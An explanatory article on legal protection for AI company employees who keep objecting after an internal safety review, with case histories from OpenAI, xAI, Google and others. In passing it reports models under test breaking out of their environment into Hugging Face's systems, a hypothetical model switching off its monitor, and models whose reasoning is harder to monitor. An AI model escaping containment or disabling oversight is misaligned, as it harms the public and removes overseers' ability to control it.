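# Whistleblower protection for AI company employees who disagree with an internal safety review

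## What does it mean to object after an internal review?

Whistleblower protection is the part of employment law that forbids employers from punishing workers who report wrongdoing or danger. Lawyers call such a report a "protected disclosure" and the punishment, such as dismissal, demotion or threats, "retaliation". Legislators wrote most of these rules for workers who reveal hidden facts, such as a bookkeeper who discovers false accounts that management wants to hide.

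Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, test their own models for danger. At the end of this internal review, someone in authority decides whether the model may go ahead. Approval is called clearance. When employees still think the model is dangerous after clearance, their managers have already considered the question, perhaps using the employees' own test results, and reached the opposite conclusion, so the employees have no secret to reveal to them. Anyone who later judges the dispute will also find that the employer has a written assessment in its favour.

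### How a frontier developer reviews a model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes one such review. The company tracks three kinds of AI capability that could lead to "severe harm": help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and speeding up AI research. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each capability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model counts as High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, for instance by giving a novice real help in making a known biological agent. It counts as Critical if it creates an unprecedented route to such harm. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them while it is still in development.

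1. Staff put the model through automated capability tests and compile a Capabilities Report. They use a version that almost never refuses a request, to approximate what a determined attacker could extract, and OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints for one-year terms, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for deeper study first, such as expert attacks on the model or laboratory trials.
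3. For a model that has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could come about, how well the safeguards work and what risk remains. The group then recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards.
4. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, which includes "accepting any residual risks". Leadership can act without the group's participation. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.
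5. For major releases OpenAI publishes the test results and its reasons, with redactions where it thinks them necessary.

Employees outside this chain can request a summary of the results and of the group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive material.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, instead publishes a Risk Report covering several models every three to six months under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Internal experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in its method. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release. The report must explain why the benefits justify the risks. At least 200 employees receive an unredacted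 copy, so a fair number of potential objectors will have read the same assessment as the people who approved it.

An employee may object to further training of a model, or to its use inside the company, long before the public hears of it, because release is only one of the decisions at stake. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different precautions at each stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from two months earlier, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward.

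The rules of review also change often. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, after models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the document, most of it from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems the company was building. An employee who claims the company broke its own rules must first establish which version was in force.

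### What the employee has signed

Most frontier developers are American, and in almost every US state employment is at-will by default, meaning either side may end it at any time, for any reason or none. Exceptions include discrimination law, individual contracts and whistleblower statutes. Outside those exceptions, showing that the dismissal was unfair, or even that the warning about the model was correct, does not help a dismissed employee.

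Two kinds of contract further limit what an employee who objects can say. A confidentiality agreement forbids an employee from sharing company information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids a current or former employee from criticising the company, even if the criticism is true and reveals no confidential information. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how both have worked in practice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million of vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement; the company backed down after press coverage. In June of that year, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns.

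Anthropic now promises in its policy not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public. The promise does not mention confidentiality, which often restricts objectors more. An employee can criticise a safety clearance in general terms without revealing confidential information, but the evidence that would persuade an outsider usually consists of test results, which belong to the company.

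### Why ordinary whistleblower law fits badly

California's general whistleblower statute protects employees in every industry when they disclose what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, points out that the statute does not cover a report of a serious danger to the public when no law has been broken, which is often the case with new risks from AI. A developer that releases a model after a careful review, sincerely believing that the remaining risk is small, may have acted lawfully even if that belief is mistaken.

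Sayidali and colleagues consider a hypothetical employee who foresaw, before the Hugging Face incident, that the model could escape its test environment and warned a government body. They think it is unclear whether the law would have protected that employee. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" only when government employees make them, and most state laws require a violation.

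Courts may come to treat some dangerous AI testing as unlawful. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, state attorney general Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that its failure to secure and monitor its tests created a public nuisance and violated the Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. If the court sides with Bonta, some careless testing will have been illegal under existing law, and an employee who warned of it could more easily claim ordinary whistleblower protection. Until the court rules, employees can't be sure whether such a warning qualifies.

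### Four objections

People who disagree with a clearance can mean quite different things by it, and the law treats the differences as important.

A *factual objection* is that the review got the facts wrong. For example, tests might place a model below the High threshold for biology, but a researcher who prompts it differently gets help that the report describes as beyond the model's ability. Such mistakes do happen. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, as reported by Constantin, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

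An employee who raises a *risk-tolerance objection* accepts the review's findings but rejects the decision. For example, a security engineer might agree with reviewers that one attack in a thousand will get past a model's safeguards, but object when the chief executive accepts that rate. Company policy can leave a lot of room for this disagreement. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of Anthropic's policy, notes that the company can report the risk across the industry as unacceptably high and still decide to proceed. An Anthropic employee could therefore fully agree with the company's description of the risk and object only to its decision to proceed.

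An employee who raises a *process objection* says that the company skipped, rushed or misreported the review. For example, a developer might release a model while a promised study with outside biologists is still running, but describe the study as complete in its published report.

The last is a *new-evidence objection*, made when new evidence emerges after a clearance that may have been sound at the time. For example, two weeks after approval, logs from internal use might show the model switching off the monitor that the safeguards depend on. Developers also revise their own conclusions in response to new evidence. In August 2026, OpenAI thought its model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* records that by 1 September further tests had convinced the company that it had.

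The process objection is the easiest to frame as a violation, because the employee only has to identify a rule and a departure from it, and need not show that the model is dangerous. Under SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier developers, the largest developers break the law if they fail to follow their published safety frameworks or make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, as LawAI explains. However, some companies separate their legal compliance documents from their wider safety policies. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices match SB 53 and the European rules, and describes the older *Preparedness Framework* as including practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic likewise deals with the statutory definitions of catastrophic risk in separate compliance documents. If a step appears only in the wider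 company policy, managers might be able to skip it without breaking any law.

The risk-tolerance objection is the hardest to frame this way because the framework expressly lets someone accept the remaining risk, and a chief executive who does so has followed the procedure. If the published report is candid about the danger, the employee cannot point to a false statement either. Only a law that protects warnings about danger itself can help, and the employee must still show that the danger is grave enough for that law to cover it.

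Factual and new-evidence objections fall somewhere in between, and either can turn into a process objection. OpenAI commits to re-examining its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected. If an employee hands over the logs and the company refuses to look at them, it has arguably departed from that commitment. Similarly, a company that makes an honest testing error breaks no promise, but it may be misleading the public if it keeps repeating the result after its staff have shown it to be wrong. Whether the law covers a concern can therefore depend on how the employee words it and whether they put it in writing before taking it further.

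### Three questions and three tiers of recipient

Whistleblower laws differ greatly in detail, but a court applying any of them has to decide what the employee disclosed, to whom, and with what belief.

California's general whistleblower statute protects a report only if it meets three conditions. The content must point to a violation of law. The recipient must be a government or law enforcement agency, a public body conducting an inquiry, a person with authority over the employee, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. And the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a violation. An accurate report of a real violation can therefore go unprotected because it was made to the wrong person.

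A clearance matters most in deciding whether the employee's belief was reasonable. A belief is reasonable if the employee actually holds it and a person with the same knowledge and training could hold it, even if it turns out to be wrong. The employer can argue that nobody could reasonably still believe in the danger after specialists had examined it and found it acceptable. An employee who objects because of new logs can reply that the specialists never saw them, but an engineer who read the full report and weighs the risk differently can't make that reply.

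An employee can raise an objection with three tiers of recipients. The first is internal and includes managers, compliance officers, reporting hotlines and the board. The second is an authority, such as a regulator, an attorney general or the police. The third is the public, which an employee reaches through the press, social media or an open letter. Protection tends to be weakest for disclosures to the public, and California's general whistleblower statute does not list the press or the public as recipients.

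Outside safety researchers don't fit comfortably into any of the three categories. They may examine a developer's models with its permission, but they are neither its managers nor a public authority, and talking to one of them is hardly publication. This gap matters in practice. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that three employees whom OpenAI dismissed that autumn allege it punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers, while OpenAI maintains that they mishandled sensitive information.

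## What has happened to AI employees who kept objecting?

Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, the three people OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, all worked on safety. The fullest account of their case is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which Hindustan Times republished from The Wall Street Journal. The two sides agree on much of what the three did, but disagree about whether OpenAI had allowed it and why it dismissed them.

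### What the three researchers wanted

Their main technical concern was the chain of thought, the written working that many current models produce before they answer. Staff can read it for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. OpenAI's researchers used it to investigate how hundreds of agents had worked together to break into Hugging Face. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper arguing that developers should preserve their ability to read a model's reasoning. Wang and leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were co-authors. By the summer of 2026, some people at AI companies were discussing designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing down fewer steps.

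Balesni wanted companies to agree not to build such models. He posted a proposal by Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, in an internal channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In August Balesni and some colleagues wrote a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also sent it to Greenblatt after removing company secrets. He says OpenAI had given him permission to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt.

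OpenAI had agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI, investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact. According to OpenAI, Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to make sure outsiders could not see the company's intellectual property. Korbak argued internally that METR would not get enough access. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

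Wang thought AI development was moving too fast and coined the term "pacing" for slowing it down so that safety work can catch up. KJZZ reported that in July more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed an open letter calling for pacing.

All three also spoke publicly while OpenAI still employed them. On 10 September Balesni wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10%, according to an AFP report in The Standard. The next day Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

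It is harder to identify a company decision that went against the three. Pachocki said publicly in September that he shared the worry about models that nobody can monitor. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by whistleblower advocates, reports that two days later OpenAI released its model Astra, which the company's own documentation describes as harder to monitor. Korbak had worked on finding the cause of this decline in monitorability. But the published accounts don't describe any of the three as contesting Astra's clearance. The three were arguing about future designs, outside investigators' access and the speed of the whole industry.

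### The investigation and the dismissals

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. To find the source of the leak, OpenAI's security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of the three had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October.

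The three say they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled. The reasons they heard in person differed. Korbak says the company objected to the way he had communicated with METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. Wang says she was told she was fired for repeatedly opening an executive's email.

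In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered these points on 8 October in a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at the company, including the Safety Advisory Group. They denied being The Information's source and said the story had damaged their own work on an agreement between companies. They wrote that Korbak had tried to follow OpenAI's policies, but the investigation was unprecedented and the company was still developing the rules for it. They said Balesni had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. By their account, Wang had access to the inbox from recruiting work, and IT had failed to remove it when she asked. When she clicked on a sensitive email by mistake, they said, she told the executive within minutes.

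The letter ended with three recommendations:

- OpenAI should keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company.
- It should not pursue developments that make its models still harder to monitor.
- It should set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

OpenAI responded the next day in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what they described in their letter. The company said its decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that it would continue to forgive good-faith mistakes. It agreed that the industry had to keep its models monitorable. It gave no details of the violations,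 saying that it generally keeps employment matters private.

OpenAI later told NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ, that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the executive's email in itself.

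### Which account is more convincing?

Most of the disagreement is about what the rules allowed. OpenAI says its policies were clear. The researchers say the rules for working with METR were changing as they worked, and that conduct normal in September became grounds for dismissal in October. OpenAI has not published the policies it relied on or the messages it says broke them, so outsiders can't check either account.

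Some of the evidence favours OpenAI, which had a real secret to protect. Even Anthropic, which in October offered METR's staff access similar to an employee's, told its own employees not to share model architectures with them because of the high risk of leaks. An employer looking for a leak would also have reason to worry about disappearing messages, although Korbak calls the setting a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. The investigation started with a news story and included other employees, which fits a search for a source better than a plan to remove three critics.

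In its public statements, OpenAI accuses the researchers of mishandling information but does not identify any document, recipient or date. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and METR has since hired him. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email, but the company later said the access was not the problem. It may have meant that it objected to what she did with the access, but it did not say so. Employees who challenge a dismissal in court often use gaps like these to argue that the stated reason is false.

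OpenAI may also have sincerely but wrongly believed that the three had leaked. On 8 October, Balesni called the dismissals pretextual and wrote on X that he believed OpenAI had fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", as Scripps News reported. Later that month, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, he said part of him wished the explanation was a badly run investigation, mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep. A dismissal based on such a mistake would be unfair, but it would not be retaliation, and at-will employment generally permits it.

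### What followed

Congress took up the case first, when 20 House Democrats, including Representative Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to OpenAI on 29 October. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else who raised safety concerns or talked to safety groups, and wanted chief executive Sam Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They requested answers by 13 November. As of early December, there appears to be no public reply, and no public sign that any of the three has sued or complained to an authority.

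California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack will probably not settle the matter either, because neither of the two claims described in International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) is about retaliation.

The letter's first recommendation has been partly met. In mid-November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study AI behaviour. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their access to unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. METR will carry out two assessments, so the researchers' fear that OpenAI would use their dismissal to drop METR has not come true.

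Employees who disagree with a clearance may still find these assessors difficult to use. If staff whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approach Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for such arrangements exist yet. But for now, employees can't count on being able to tell Apollo something without OpenAI's knowledge.

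Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. His account is second-hand, and he is in dispute with the company. But OpenAI's silence about the details would plausibly have this effect whatever the company's motive, because employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell how to avoid doing it.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

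A less famous case at OpenAI is closer to that of an employee whose managers have already considered the danger. Months before the attack, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly for the models to ship on time. Constantin's source for this is the lawmakers' letter, which cites The New York Times.

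This was a disagreement about how much risk to accept for speed, and the executives had the authority to decide. The attack then showed that the employees were at least partly right. In late October, OpenAI said that its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead when it ran them on a replay of the incident. OpenAI built the monitors after the attack, so the replay doesn't prove that monitoring in July would have worked as well, but it suggests that the employees had identified a serious gap.

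According to the lawmakers, OpenAI left these warnings out when it answered an earlier letter from Casar in August. The public accounts don't record what happened to the two employees or whether they took the matter further. If they didn't, the public learned of their objection only because of the accident.

### Earlier dismissals at OpenAI

Leopold Aschenbrenner's case resembles the 2026 dismissals. He worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. He wrote to the board that the company was not doing enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted at the time that it was unclear what the two had leaked.

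Aschenbrenner says he shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. OpenAI later said it appreciated the concerns he raised and that they did not lead to his departure. As in 2026, the company and the researcher disagreed about whether seeking ordinary professional feedback from outsiders was a leak. Because his warning was about the theft of secrets, the company could also argue that he should have been especially careful with documents.

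In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed an executive who had opposed "adult mode", a plan to let ChatGPT produce sexual content for adult users. Before the feature launched, she had warned that it would harm users and that safeguards against child exploitation were not effective enough, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), a press release from the advocacy group Demand Progress. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, an accusation she called absolutely false, and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

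### Two lawsuits

Most of these disputes never reach a court, where both sides would have to produce evidence. Two employees of other companies have sued.

Devin Kim joined Elon Musk's company xAI in 2024 and worked on post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour after its initial training. Daily Journal's *Former xAI engineer alleges retaliation over AI safety warnings* (2026) reports his claim that xAI fired him after he repeatedly warned its leaders about dangers posed by its chatbot Grok. BAM Law's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, a summary by an employment law firm, says he was dismissed in September 2025, days before he was due to present his safety findings to leadership. The timing suggests retaliation, but this is one side's allegation, and a court would also need to hear what xAI knew and when it decided to dismiss him.

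Kim sued xAI and SpaceX in June 2026. His claims include retaliation under California's general whistleblower statute and wrongful termination in violation of public policy (Sanford Heisler, *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX*, 2026). He lost his job before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so the case may show how much the older law protects an employee who raises AI dangers only with the people in charge.

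Robert Gruendel was head of product safety at Figure AI, which makes humanoid robots. In a federal lawsuit filed in November 2025, he alleges that he warned executives the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He also says the company gutted a safety plan after showing it to prospective investors. Figure dismissed him in September 2025, days after what he describes as his most direct and best-documented complaints. Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance and calls his allegations falsehoods.

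Gruendel's claim about the investors may be more useful legally than his warning about the robots' strength. A court can compare the plan the investors saw with the one the company kept, without deciding how dangerous the robots were. The warning would need expert evidence, and Figure could answer it with its own experts.

### Two employees who went outside the company

In 2022, Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, came to believe that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. His claim was about the model's interests rather than danger to people, but his case is closely relevant because he kept objecting after an internal review. He took his evidence to managers, and Google had ethicists and technologists review it. They told him that it did not support his claim. He went on to take complaints about Google to Congress, speak to The Washington Post and publish conversations with the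 model. Google put him on paid leave in June and dismissed him in July. It called his claims wholly unfounded and said he had persistently violated its employment and data security policies.

Google's dismissal of Lemoine is easier to explain than the OpenAI cases because he published his conversations with LaMDA. People still dispute whether he was justified. Very few specialists agreed with his claims about LaMDA, and an employer defending a dismissal would emphasize that.

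In December 2023 Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, found what he considered a way around the safeguards of DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image generator that Microsoft used in its own products. Microsoft referred him to OpenAI. He then published an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI to withdraw the model, and deleted the letter when Microsoft's lawyers told him to. In January 2024 he wrote to members of Congress and Washington State's attorney general, and in March to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board. By March he was complaining that Microsoft's Copilot Designer produced violent and sexualised images.

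OpenAI said Jones's technique did not bypass its safety systems. Microsoft said it was committed to addressing employees' concerns under its policies, and soon began blocking some of the prompts he had criticised. He still had his job when he wrote to the commission.

Jones contacted more outside recipients than Lemoine did and kept his job, at least for those months. He had deleted the post when told to, and most of his later letters went to authorities. The products were also on the market, so anyone could reproduce his results without company documents. Any of these differences might explain why Microsoft treated him less harshly than Google treated Lemoine, as might the fact that they worked for different companies.

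### Leaving before speaking

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned publicly days after METR published its report on the Hugging Face attack in late August 2026. He told the Journal that the report was a turning point for him. When he resigned, he warned that some AI researchers believed their own products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. AFP reported that he accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives".

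Because Coxon had already left, he had no dismissal to dispute, and his warning was general enough that he didn't need confidential test results to make it. The warning also had an effect, as both Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, endorsed the idea of pacing development after he resigned. But he gave up his job and any further chance to argue from inside the company.

Others have left after losing an argument. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, from May 2024, reported that eight people known for safety concerns had recently left the company. One was Jan Leike, who co-led the superalignment team. He wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities and had reached a breaking point. OpenAI had promised his team 20% of its computing power, but he said the team was struggling to get computing resources. Another was Daniel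 Kokotajlo, whose dispute over his exit agreement later became public. Only two of the eight, Aschenbrenner and Izmailov, had reportedly been fired.

### How many of these cases followed a clearance?

The table sorts the cases by the kind of objection, who received it, and whether the company had already made the disputed decision. Several employees raised more than one kind of objection, so some entries are matters of judgement.

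| Employee | Kind of objection | Recipients | Had the company already decided? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak (OpenAI) | Process: too little access for METR | Managers, outside researchers, public | Yes, on METR's access; no known clearance |
| Balesni (OpenAI) | Risk tolerance: less readable models | Managers, board member, outside researchers, public | Not on the future designs he opposed |
| Wang (OpenAI) | Risk tolerance: pace of development | Colleagues, public | No single decision |
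| Two unnamed employees (OpenAI) | Process and risk tolerance: poor monitoring | Executives | Yes, executives kept to the schedule |
| Aschenbrenner (OpenAI) | Factual: weak security | Board, outside researchers | Unclear |
| Executive (OpenAI) | Factual and risk tolerance: "adult mode" | Inside the company | Planned, not launched |
| Kim (xAI) | Unclear: dangers of Grok | Company leaders | Unclear |
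| Gruendel (Figure AI) | Factual and process: robot safety | Executives | Yes, on the safety plan, by his account |
| Lemoine (Google) | Factual: model sentience | Managers, Congress, press | Yes, Google had reviewed his claim |
| Jones (Microsoft) | New evidence: faulty safeguards | Managers, OpenAI, public, authorities | Yes, the products were on sale |
| Coxon (Anthropic) | Risk tolerance: the whole industry | Public, after resigning | No single decision |

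Lemoine's is the only case in which the company is known to have formally reviewed the employee's claim and rejected it before he went public. Jones comes close because he kept objecting to products that were already on sale, and the two OpenAI employees come close because executives overruled their warning about monitoring. AI whistleblower laws are meant to address cases in which a developer formally clears a frontier model, an employee keeps warning that it could cause a catastrophe, and the company dismisses the employee for doing so. None of the known cases has all these features, so the first courts to decide such a case will have little to compare it with.

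The list also cannot show how often AI companies punish people who disagree. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed the letter calling for slower development, and there are no reports of mass dismissals among them. This partly supports OpenAI's claim that it tolerates criticism. But signing a letter with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than arguing alone with a vice president about what outside investigators may see, and people who object alone are the most likely to need legal protection.

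The cases that became public are also unrepresentative. The public doesn't hear about employees who lost the argument and stayed quiet, or about those whose managers listened and delayed a release. People who settle with their employer may have signed an agreement not to discuss it. Those who do speak are often angry, well known or both, while the company has legal and practical reasons to say little about former staff. A series of dismissals in which the employer cites a leak or poor performance could therefore mean that companies are hiding retaliation, or that they disciplined a few employees for ordinary reasons and the press reported only the ones who had talked about safety.

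## How can an employee object inside the company?

Most of the employees in these cases raised their concerns with managers, executives or the board, usually before anyone outside the company knew about the concerns. Some developers have published policies for doing this, often called whistleblowing or "raising concerns" policies. These explain in some detail how to file a report, but offer much less to an employee whose concern the company has already considered and rejected.

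### OpenAI's two kinds of report

OpenAI (2026) revised its *Raising Concerns Policy* in January. The policy covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. It also covers former employees and job applicants where EU law requires this.

OpenAI separates misconduct from what it calls AI safety concerns. Misconduct means breaking a law or a company policy, and includes intentional violations of the company's rules on AI safety. An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. Both a gap in a launch process and safeguards too weak for a known risk would count.

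When an employee reports misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and, if the allegation is credible, gives the case to an investigator, who collects documents and interviews people. The employee should receive an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. In serious cases, the company may notify the board's Audit Committee.

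OpenAI's process for AI safety concerns is less formal. The company wants staff to discuss them with colleagues first, because judging them takes a lot of context. Employees can also go to the Compliance team at any time, either directly or through the Integrity Line, a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. Compliance consults experts on the subject, then either concludes that the right people have made or are making the decision, or passes the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation. It promises to tell the employee when the review is over but sets no deadline.

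OpenAI says it can't use the hotline's metadata to identify an anonymous reporter. That protects the reporter less when the concern is very specialised. If only four people ran a particular biology test, a report that quotes its results strongly hints at who wrote it.

### What OpenAI does with a rejected concern

Compliance checks whether the right decision makers had "sufficient information", but does not have to judge whether their decision was correct. This works well for an objection based on new evidence. If logs show that a model switched off its monitor two weeks after it was cleared, the people who approved it can't have considered those logs, so Compliance has a clear reason to escalate.

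The same check is little help with an objection about risk tolerance. If the security engineer thinks that letting through one attack in a thousand is too many, compliance would ask whether the chief executive knew the figure when he accepted it. If he did, compliance can close the matter, even if the engineer is right that the rate is too high. A factual objection could end the same way if the reviewers saw the employee's contrary result and found it unconvincing.

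An employee who objects to how a safety review was conducted can report misconduct and get an investigator if managers deliberately skipped a required test. If they skipped it by mistake, the report may count only as a safety concern, since OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework as an example of one. The employee often can't know whether managers skipped the test deliberately until someone investigates.

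Escalation may also bring the concern back to the Safety Advisory Group or senior leadership, who have already approved the model. The board's committee is further from the original decision, but Compliance chooses whether to involve it, and the policy lists no way to contact the board directly. OpenAI also describes no way to appeal. Some other high-risk fields have formal procedures for dissent after a decision, but this policy has nothing comparable.

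OpenAI is fairly open about these limits. It warns staff that they may not always be satisfied with the outcome, and that when a decision was well-intentioned, soundly reasoned and properly debated, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This is defensible, because a company with hundreds of safety researchers could hardly release anything if any one of them could restart a review by disagreeing.

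But an employee also needs to know whether it is safe to keep objecting. OpenAI forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith. For safety concerns, it defines good faith as a reasonable belief that the matter "needs to be further addressed", so an employee doesn't have to prove the danger, or even that the review was wrong. However, a manager could argue that a concern needs no further attention once the board's committee has looked at it, and OpenAI does not explain whether the employee's belief can still be reasonable then. OpenAI also excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from its definition of retaliation. If someone who keeps reopening settled questions gets a poor performance rating, that could be retaliation or performance management.

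OpenAI allows staff to report to an outside authority in good faith, whatever the internal result and without telling the company first. Its examples include Congress and the California Attorney General's hotline, which it says employees can use to report potentially catastrophic safety issues. The main part of the policy lists media leaks as misconduct, but in an appendix for the EU, OpenAI acknowledges that the law there can protect going public in limited circumstances.

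The policy's examples of misconduct include improper system access, unauthorised disclosure to third parties and the use of unapproved communication channels. OpenAI published these examples almost nine months before it dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni, which supports its claim that it had rules about this kind of conduct. But they are too general to show whether Korbak was allowed to use Signal for his job as METR's contact, or whether Balesni had permission to send Greenblatt the proposal.

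### What the other companies have published

Anthropic kept its whistleblowing policy private until late 2025. *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a compilation of companies' survey answers, still listed it as non-public in November of that year. The compilation was published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology and grades AI companies on safety.

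Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three channels for employees with safety concerns:

- an emergency system for incidents in which someone may be using its services to do harm
- a general forum for suggesting safety improvements
- an anonymous channel for reporting potential violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy

As Anthropic describes them, none of the three channels is specifically for challenging a safety review's clearance. The anonymous channel suits an employee who thinks the company skipped a step in its policy. An employee who accepts that everyone followed the policy but thinks the remaining risk is too high seems able to object only in the forum, where the objection would be one suggestion among many.

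The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, read Anthropic's policy when it came out. According to AIWI, Anthropic states that it considers internal reports of noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy legally protected from retaliation. AIWI could not tell which law Anthropic had in mind. The answer matters to an employee relying on the statement, because a court applies the statute's conditions regardless of what the company believes it covers. AIWI was also unsure how far the policy extends to research partners and contractors.

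At that time, according to AIWI, four of six major AI companies still did not publish their whistleblowing policies. Whistleblower-Netzwerk (2025), a German association that backed AIWI's campaign for publication, had earlier named Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral among those that did not. Since SB 53 took effect, the largest developers have had to give some of their staff an anonymous internal channel, so a company may have a channel even if its policy is unpublished. But without a published policy, job applicants, regulators and the public can't compare what the company promised with what it did.

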